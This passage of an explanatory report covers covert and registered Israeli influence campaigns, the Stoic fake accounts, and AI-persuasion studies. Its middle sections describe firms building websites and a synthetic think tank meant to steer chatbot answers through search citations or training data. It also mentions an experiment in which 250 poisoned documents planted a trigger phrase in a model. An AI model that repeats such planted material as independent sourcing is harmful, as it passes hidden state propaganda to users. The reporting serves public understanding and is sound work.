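The sourcing is unusually good for a covert operation. The members were well placed to know, some still worked at the ministry, and the documents mean the story does not depend only on memory or on grudges against the minister. But all the sources are anonymous, and readers have only the newspaper's description of the documents. The two newspapers may also have spoken to some of the same people. The Canadian Press, which covered the story the same day, said it had not independently verified the claims.

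The ministry denied all of it. JNS's *J’lem pans ‘NYT’ story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress* quotes a spokesman as saying that the ministry "does not engage in disinformation campaigns" and that claims of a connection to Stoic have no foundation. Israel's embassy in Ottawa sent CKOM's source, the Canadian Press, a fuller statement on behalf of the ministry and Voices of Israel, denying that either had "any connection or collaborative activities" with Stoic. The minister, Amichai Chikli, wrote on X that there was "no engagement" with the company and accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers.

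The ministry's denial of "disinformation" could be true, because a campaign can hide its sponsor while spreading true reports, as much of this one did. Its denial of any connection to Stoic is hard to reconcile with the newspapers' account. Even if an intermediary had signed the contract, a ministry that ordered and paid for the campaign could hardly claim to have no connection with the firm that ran it. Either the ministry's statement is false or the newspapers' sources and documents are wrong. The newspapers' account is more likely, given the number of insiders and the second newsroom's reporting, but it has far less technical evidence behind it than the case against Stoic.

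### Reactions in Israel, Canada and the United States

The sharpest criticism in Israel came from Michael Oren, a defender of the country and former ambassador to Washington, who wrote that he was "appalled". He said that, if the report was true, the campaign had flagrantly violated American law and done Israel strategic damage in wartime. He called on the government to investigate, denounce the campaign and dismiss those responsible. Chikli replied that Oren was "appalled for attention", JTA reported.

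FakeReporter's director, Achiya Schatz, called Israel's role reckless and probably ineffective. He told Huo he did not expect much of an outcry in Israel, because Israelis feel under constant attack on social media and "shooting back" seems reasonable to many of them. He added that his group's earlier reports on Israeli influence campaigns had made little impact.

In the Toronto Star's *Feds raise concern over 'Islamophobic' campaign* (2024), a spokesperson for Canada's foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, says the ministry had conveyed its concerns to the Israeli government. Its Rapid Response Mechanism, which monitors foreign state-sponsored misinformation, was investigating. The unit had corroborated "elements" of the allegations, which the spokesperson would not specify, but could not "decisively attribute" the campaign to a state. That was on 11 June, only six days after the allegations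 appeared, so this is little guide to what the unit may have found later.

US officials said less, although US lawmakers had been the main targets. On the day of the New York Times story, a reporter asked the State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, how the campaign differed from what Iran, Russia and China do. Miller would not comment on the facts, but said that the United States had "very clear laws" on foreign influence campaigns and enforced them vigorously. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel’s covert info bots targeting America met with hypocritical silence*, an opinion article published more than three weeks later, this was the only time the Biden administration had acknowledged the story. But the article also mentions that the White House's National Security Council told Wired it had no knowledge of the campaign.

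In Congress, the office of Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked for a briefing. Senator Richard Blumenthal, whom the fake accounts had targeted at least 88 times, told Politico that he wanted to know "exactly what was done by whom". More than a dozen other targeted lawmakers did not reply to Politico. Responsible Statecraft counted only one member of Congress, Mark Pocan, who had mentioned the allegation on social media. The correct count is at least two, because Ritchie Torres had attacked the operation on X within two days and demanded that "the blithering idiots" behind it lose their jobs.

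The article contrasts this near-silence with the American response to Russia's campaign around the 2016 election, which also used fake accounts posing as Americans and led to charges against 13 Russians and three companies. The comparison is a little unfair, because prosecutors did not bring those charges until February 2018. Three weeks without charges over the Israeli campaign would prove nothing. The lawmakers' reluctance to ask who had impersonated their constituents is more significant, since asking required no evidence from prosecutors.

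In late July, 30 organisations wrote to President Biden to demand a federal investigation and accountability, according to *Dozens of Civil Society Organizations Demand Federal Investigation Into Israeli Campaign*, an announcement by the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), which signed the letter. They argued that the government had a duty to protect Americans from foreign governments that spread disinformation, target elected officials and intimidate civil society. The Intercept (2024) reported that the letter relied on investigations by The New York Times, Haaretz and the Guardian. Its demands therefore covered the wider advocacy spending that Chikli had overseen as well as Stoic's fake accounts.

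## What Israel and other democracies have done since mid-2024

Two more networks of fake pro-Israel accounts became public in late 2024, though most of their known activity took place before Stoic was exposed. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X*, published in November, covers more than fifty accounts. Two of them, created in 2016, had no posts until 21 January 2024, when they began posting four minutes apart. The accounts mainly promoted posts by real supporters of Israel, but some of their own posts spread well beyond the network, and one drew over 1.1 million views. DFRLab did not know whether the accounts had any link to Stoic. They often shared graphics from the Israel Digital Army, a group that recruited volunteers online, so enthusiasts could have run them without a government's help.

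The evidence of a link to Stoic is stronger for the network DFRLab described in December, which attacked Qatar during the campus protests. At least twelve of its accounts promoted The Good Samaritan, three linked to Non-Agenda, and five with Indian names replied to Indian politicians much as Stoic's accounts had. Forty-three of them last posted on 28 May 2024, the day before Meta named Stoic. An operator who knew about Meta's announcement in advance might have shut them down, but X could also have suspended many of them at once. DFRLab could not prove the link, and neither study shows Stoic operating after its exposure.

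One Israeli covert operation continued after the scandal broke. According to *The Eighth Front*, a 2026 Quincy Institute paper, the Israeli military's spokesperson unit ran a supposed news organisation called Fact Check from October 2023 to December 2024. A few of its videos drew hundreds of thousands of views. Quincy is a Washington think tank that argues for military restraint and persistently criticises US policy, including American support for Israel.

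### From fake citizens to registered agents

Most of what Israel has since done in the United States is at least partly on the public record because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). The 1938 law allows foreign propaganda but requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department, file their contracts and payments, submit copies of what they distribute, and label it with the client's name. It is debatable whether FARA applied to Stoic, which was based in Tel Aviv, because the law covers work done inside the United States. Being based abroad would not by itself have protected the firm from prosecution. In 2018, US prosecutors charged the Russians who had posed as Americans with conspiring to obstruct, among other things, the government's administration of FARA.

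Israel used to avoid registration under FARA. A leaked 2018 strategy memo quoted by Quincy warned that complying with the law would damage the reputation of American groups that took Israeli money and direction. By late 2024 this approach had lost support, and the director-general of the Diaspora Affairs Ministry said the work of Voices of Israel had "failed by every conceivable parameter". The Foreign Ministry under Gideon Sa'ar took the lead, with 545 million shekels (about $150 million) for public diplomacy. American firms began to register. Quincy counts 17 newly registered firms in 2024 and 2025 and more than $100 million in FARA spending since 2023, and says Israel is on pace to be the largest spender under the law in 2026.

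Quincy's headline figure of more than $1 billion spent on public diplomacy since October 2023 calls for more caution. Elsewhere in the paper, Quincy describes the same money as "allocated" and puts the proposed budget for 2026 alone at about $750 million, so much of the total was probably still planned spending when the paper came out. The total also covers items unrelated to AI or concealment, such as delegations of pastors and advertisements in Times Square.

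### Websites written for chatbots

The largest contract went to Clock Tower X, a firm owned by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Havas, a French advertising group, hired it for the Foreign Ministry in 2025. The contract calls for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", meaning material intended to make chatbots' answers more favourable to Israel. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* reported in April 2026 that Parscale's team had built nine websites for this purpose. The team also built an imitation AI platform to test which pages chatbots would draw on, and found that well-sourced, tightly organised pages in a factual tone did best.

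Filings reviewed in The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) show that the firm had received $15 million from Israel by 3 March. Axios's figure of $9 million is probably too low, and may have counted only the latest agreement. The contract is worth $46.5 million for the whole year. It covers social media videos, advertising and pro-Israel messages on a Christian radio network as well as manipulating chatbots, although headlines often present the full sum as the price of the chatbot work alone. *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money* (Cleveland-Stout and Sweet, 2026) reports that Parscale passed millions on to his longtime allies' companies.

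A website can reach a chatbot's users in two ways. The chatbot may search the web while answering and cite the page, so the user can at least see a link. Or a developer may include the page in a model's training data, and the chatbot can then repeat the page's claims without citing a source.

The first route failed in early tests. Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language taken from one of Parscale's sites, but ChatGPT cited none of them. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* reports the same result for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) describes a campaign that was working by the summer. Its reporters asked Perplexity, an AI search service, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes", and its top source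 was Allyvia, one of Parscale's sites. These tests used a few questions on products that change from week to week, so they show that a chatbot can rely on such a site but not how often it happens.

The second route is harder to judge. The Guardian found 294 pages from seven of the sites in the July index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Those pages are a tiny fraction of the billions in the archive, which developers filter heavily. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which people worried about such numbers often cite, 250 malicious documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing how a model describes a war should be much harder, because it was trained on millions of other pages about that war.

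In August 2026 a second contractor, the New York production company Piro, went further in imitating an independent source. Its Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports, with more than 560,000 words in total, in nine days. Nearly every title was a question that someone might type into a chatbot. The institute has no known legal existence, address or named staff. For *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, 404 Media ran three of the reports through a detection tool, which flagged everything except the bibliographies as AI-written. Responsible Statecraft tested twelve with a different tool for *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), and all twelve were flagged. Detectors make mistakes, but it is difficult to see how a small firm could have produced 73 reports in two days without AI.

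The reports cite real sources, and some contradict the Israeli government, but they are slanted by the points they repeat. The Guardian counted 20 reports that answered accusations of genocide or apartheid by noting that no court had reached a verdict. It also counted 88 that cited the same study of antisemitic comments on European Facebook pages, including a report about land registration.

Politico, which first reported on the institute, found that ChatGPT and Perplexity cited it, according to Calcalist. After the press exposed the site, ChatGPT's answers to The Guardian's reporters included a warning about a "significant controversy" over its funding, so press coverage can evidently enter a chatbot's answers as quickly as propaganda does.

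### What registration reveals and what it leaves hidden

This work is much better documented than Stoic's. The Justice Department's files identify the contractors, the intermediary and the client, and they include the posts. A publishing calendar that Clock Tower X filed for Allyvia (2026) and its sister brands shows the same few sentences going out on several social media accounts within minutes. Stoic's fake Americans also repeated the same sentences, but here every account carries the brand's name. Parscale told the Washington Examiner, "You didn't 'uncover' anything," and he is largely right, because the firm gave the government a copy.

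Registration tells the people who receive the messages much less. Each of Parscale's sites says at the bottom that the material comes from Clock Tower X on behalf of the State of Israel, and Hanover's pages carry a similar notice. Someone who reads a chatbot's summary doesn't see these notices. Drop Site's reporters asked chatbots about the latest news from Paxpoint, another of the sites. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mentioned the connection to Israel, but Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot did not.

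Hanover also misled readers who did visit its site. An early version said the institute operated without outside funding, and Hanover later insisted this "was true when it was written". Yet 404 Media found an invoice dated 30 April for $900,000 to develop Piro's project, more than three months before the first reports appeared.

Other parts of the work lack even a footer. Since November 2025, groups calling themselves Friends for Peace and Partners in Peace have sent Americans text messages that ask for their views on Israel and link to Clock Tower X's material. Quincy reports that Parscale's firm paid an AI chatbot company more than $6 million to lead the texting, and a lawyer who specialises in FARA said the messages should identify the client. Ynet's *$45 million for AI text messages* (2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal also found that Israel had funded AI-generated texts. A firm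 called Bridges Partners managed a network of influencers under the "Esther Project", according to Justice Department filings described in The Forward's *Israel's secret 'Esther Project'*. Quincy puts the project's budget at $900,000 for 14 to 18 people, none of whom had registered under FARA.

The money has also become harder to trace. Havas's American subsidiary used to itemise in its filings what it received for the Israeli account. It ended its registration on 31 October 2025, a week after Havas's German company began paying Clock Tower X directly. The German company does not have to file anything, according to The Guardian.

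The filing that describes work most like Stoic's campaign came from SKDK, a public relations firm close to the Democratic Party. Its $600,000 agreement of April 2025 included a "bot-based program" to amplify pro-Israel messages on Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. The news site Sludge reported this from the filing, and SKDK announced the next day that it was dropping the contract, which is the kind of result that supporters of disclosure hope for. The firm said that it had done only media relations, and nobody has shown that any bots ran.

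Israel's Foreign Ministry says that the state does not conduct "influence operations" in the United States and takes great care to follow American law. But in July 2026 JD Vance, the US vice president, said on a podcast that a "very discreet, extremely well-funded campaign" had tried to derail his negotiations with Iran. He was referring to a Time investigation. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump’s former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) reports that the investigation found Parscale had built a network of paid influencers. Parscale rejected the accusation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance’s claim of Israeli influence campaign*. No senior official had spoken so bluntly about Stoic's fake voters, perhaps because those had not interfered with the administration's own policy.

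### Covert accounts aimed at Iran

Newer evidence of fully covert work comes from outside the United States. *We Say You Want a Revolution*, an October 2025 report by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 fake X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. The accounts date from 2023, but nearly all their activity began in January 2025. During Israel's bombing of Evin prison in Tehran that June, the network posted an AI-generated video of the strike so quickly that the researchers suspected its operators knew of the attack in advance.

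Citizen Lab compared several explanations and judged that the "hypothesis most consistent with the available evidence" was that an unidentified Israeli government agency, or a contractor under its close supervision, was running the network. This attribution rests mainly on timing and content, and it is weaker than the case against Stoic.

The same month, Haaretz, citing people with direct knowledge, reported on a Persian-language campaign that used fake accounts and AI tools to promote Reza Pahlavi, the son of Iran's last shah. It reported that a private body with Israeli government support had funded the campaign. This makes Citizen Lab's hypothesis more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because a private operator with state money is not a state agency. If both reports are right, Israel was still willing to use fake accounts after the embarrassment of 2024, though it may have become more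 careful about aiming them at Americans.

### Other democracies

Most of the recent public evidence about the United States comes from procurement documents. In October 2024 The Intercept published one in which the Joint Special Operations Command, part of US Special Operations Command, sought technology to create convincing online personas of people who do not exist, complete with faces, video and sound. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a second document, a request for AI systems that could influence foreign audiences and "suppress dissenting arguments" with little human involvement. What the Pentagon did in the Philippines with older tools is a reason to take these requests seriously, but they do not show that a supplier delivered the technology or that anyone used it.

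The evidence is firmer for an operation in the Philippines itself. In June 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts linked to Comm&Sense, a marketing company in Manila. The operators had used ChatGPT to write large numbers of short comments for TikTok and Facebook, many praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. or mocking his vice president and rival, Sara Duterte. As with Stoic, OpenAI could name the firm but not its client. The comments targeted Filipinos, so the case is evidence of covert AI use in a democracy's domestic politics rather than of one democracy trying to influence another.

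### Fewer people watching

While these campaigns grew, the United States closed or cut several of the offices that worked to detect them. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which tracked foreign propaganda, closed in December 2024 after Congress failed to renew its mandate, and the department shut its small successor office in April 2025. On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force and limited criminal charges under FARA to conduct resembling traditional espionage. In August 2025, the director of national intelligence announced deep cuts to the centre that coordinated intelligence on foreign influence.

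FARA remains in force, and the Justice Department can still demand registration through civil cases. But an influencer who takes Israeli money without registering, or a firm that leaves the label off its text messages, now has little reason to fear prosecution. In November 2025 two private groups, Quincy and the watchdog Public Citizen, asked the department to make Bridges Partners name its influencers. Much of what the public knows about these contracts comes from a few people at groups like these. Nick Cleveland-Stout, for instance, works at Quincy, co-wrote The Intercept's article on Parscale's payments and was The Guardian's main expert on Hanover. These are few sources for such a large subject, although anyone can check the filings.

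### Should democracies do this?

The threat from adversaries' online influence campaigns is real, and defenders of Israel's campaign usually begin with it. Benjamin Netanyahu has compared Israel's position online to fighting fighter jets with "Polish cavalry". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl contains pages from Pravda, a large Russia-aligned network of websites, helped by site maps that make the pages easy to collect. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the company's August 2026 ban of Russian accounts that were promoting an "expert community" supposedly based in Israel. An adversary's fake accounts are a reason to expose those accounts, but they don't justify deceiving third parties such as the members of Congress who received Stoic's replies, who had not attacked Israel with bots.

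A better argument is that influence is cheaper than force and kills fewer people. Stoic's reported $2 million budget would buy very little in a war, and many people would accept the deception if fake accounts could hasten the end of a hostile government without bombing. PRISONBREAK fits this argument poorly, though, because its posts accompanied the bombing.

An Iranian may dismiss a true report because it comes from Israel but might believe it from a neighbour, which is an argument for hiding the source. This argument has some force where a government censors the press and punishes readers of foreign news. It has very little in the United States, where Israel can buy advertisements, brief reporters and lobby Congress under its own name. Hiding the source there mainly deprives people of information they would want when judging the message.

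The damage is greatest when the audience is a legislature. A fake voter misleads lawmakers about their constituents, even if every word of the message is true. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, tested how well legislators can protect themselves from such messages. They sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, an early language model, to about 7,000 American state legislators. The legislators answered GPT-3's emails less often, but the difference was under two percentage points. Models have improved enormously since then. If offices respond by distrusting all such messages, they will also discount what real constituents write.

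Exposure also harms the sponsor. Michael Oren complained in 2024 about strategic damage as well as the law, and by July 2026 Israeli officials were telling Ynet that the government had "paid a lot of money, but the situation only got worse". Polls moved against Israel throughout, though the war is a far more likely cause than any campaign.

*Government Use of Deepfakes* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian 2024), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers a way to weigh such claims. It argues that democratic governments should generally avoid deepfakes but might justify one in rare cases. Officials should first consider whether the deepfake is likely to work, who will see it, what harm it could do, whether it is legal, who the target is, what the goal is, and whether anyone could trace it back to them. Stoic's campaign consisted mostly of text, but the same questions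 apply reasonably well. It drew little engagement, was aimed at the public and legislature of an ally, and impersonated members of a minority. Its legality was doubtful, and outsiders traced it to a contractor within four months. Only the goal, keeping military aid during a war, counts much in its favor, and Israel was already pursuing that goal openly. PRISONBREAK does better on the target and the audience, if one accepts the aim of toppling Iran's government, but no better on the risk of harm, because Iranians might have acted on its calls to revolt.

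### Whether AI persuasion works

Experiments since Stoic's campaign make it hard to dismiss AI persuasion as ineffective, despite Stoic's poor results. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) measured how far 76,977 people in Britain agreed with a political position before and after discussing it with a language model. The study covered 707 issues and 19 models. The models changed people's minds, and a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message of about 200 words. Extra training for persuasion raised the effect by up to 51%. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which people often fear most, added much less.

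*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conversations with an AI model change voting preferences. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by around 10 points.

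Participants in these studies had agreed to a conversation and paid attention to it. Stoic's accounts left comments of a sentence or two under posts about fire safety, and hardly anyone responded. So the experiments suggest that its campaign failed to get people to listen, not that it secretly succeeded. A sponsor can work on getting people to listen, and a text message that asks for someone's opinion of Israel, with a chatbot ready to reply, is already much closer to the experiments than anything Stoic did.

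Hackenburg and colleagues also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The models persuaded people largely by packing the conversation with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A government that wanted to spread only true messages through hidden messengers would therefore have to give up some persuasive power, and because its name would not be on the messages, it would have little to lose by accepting less accuracy.
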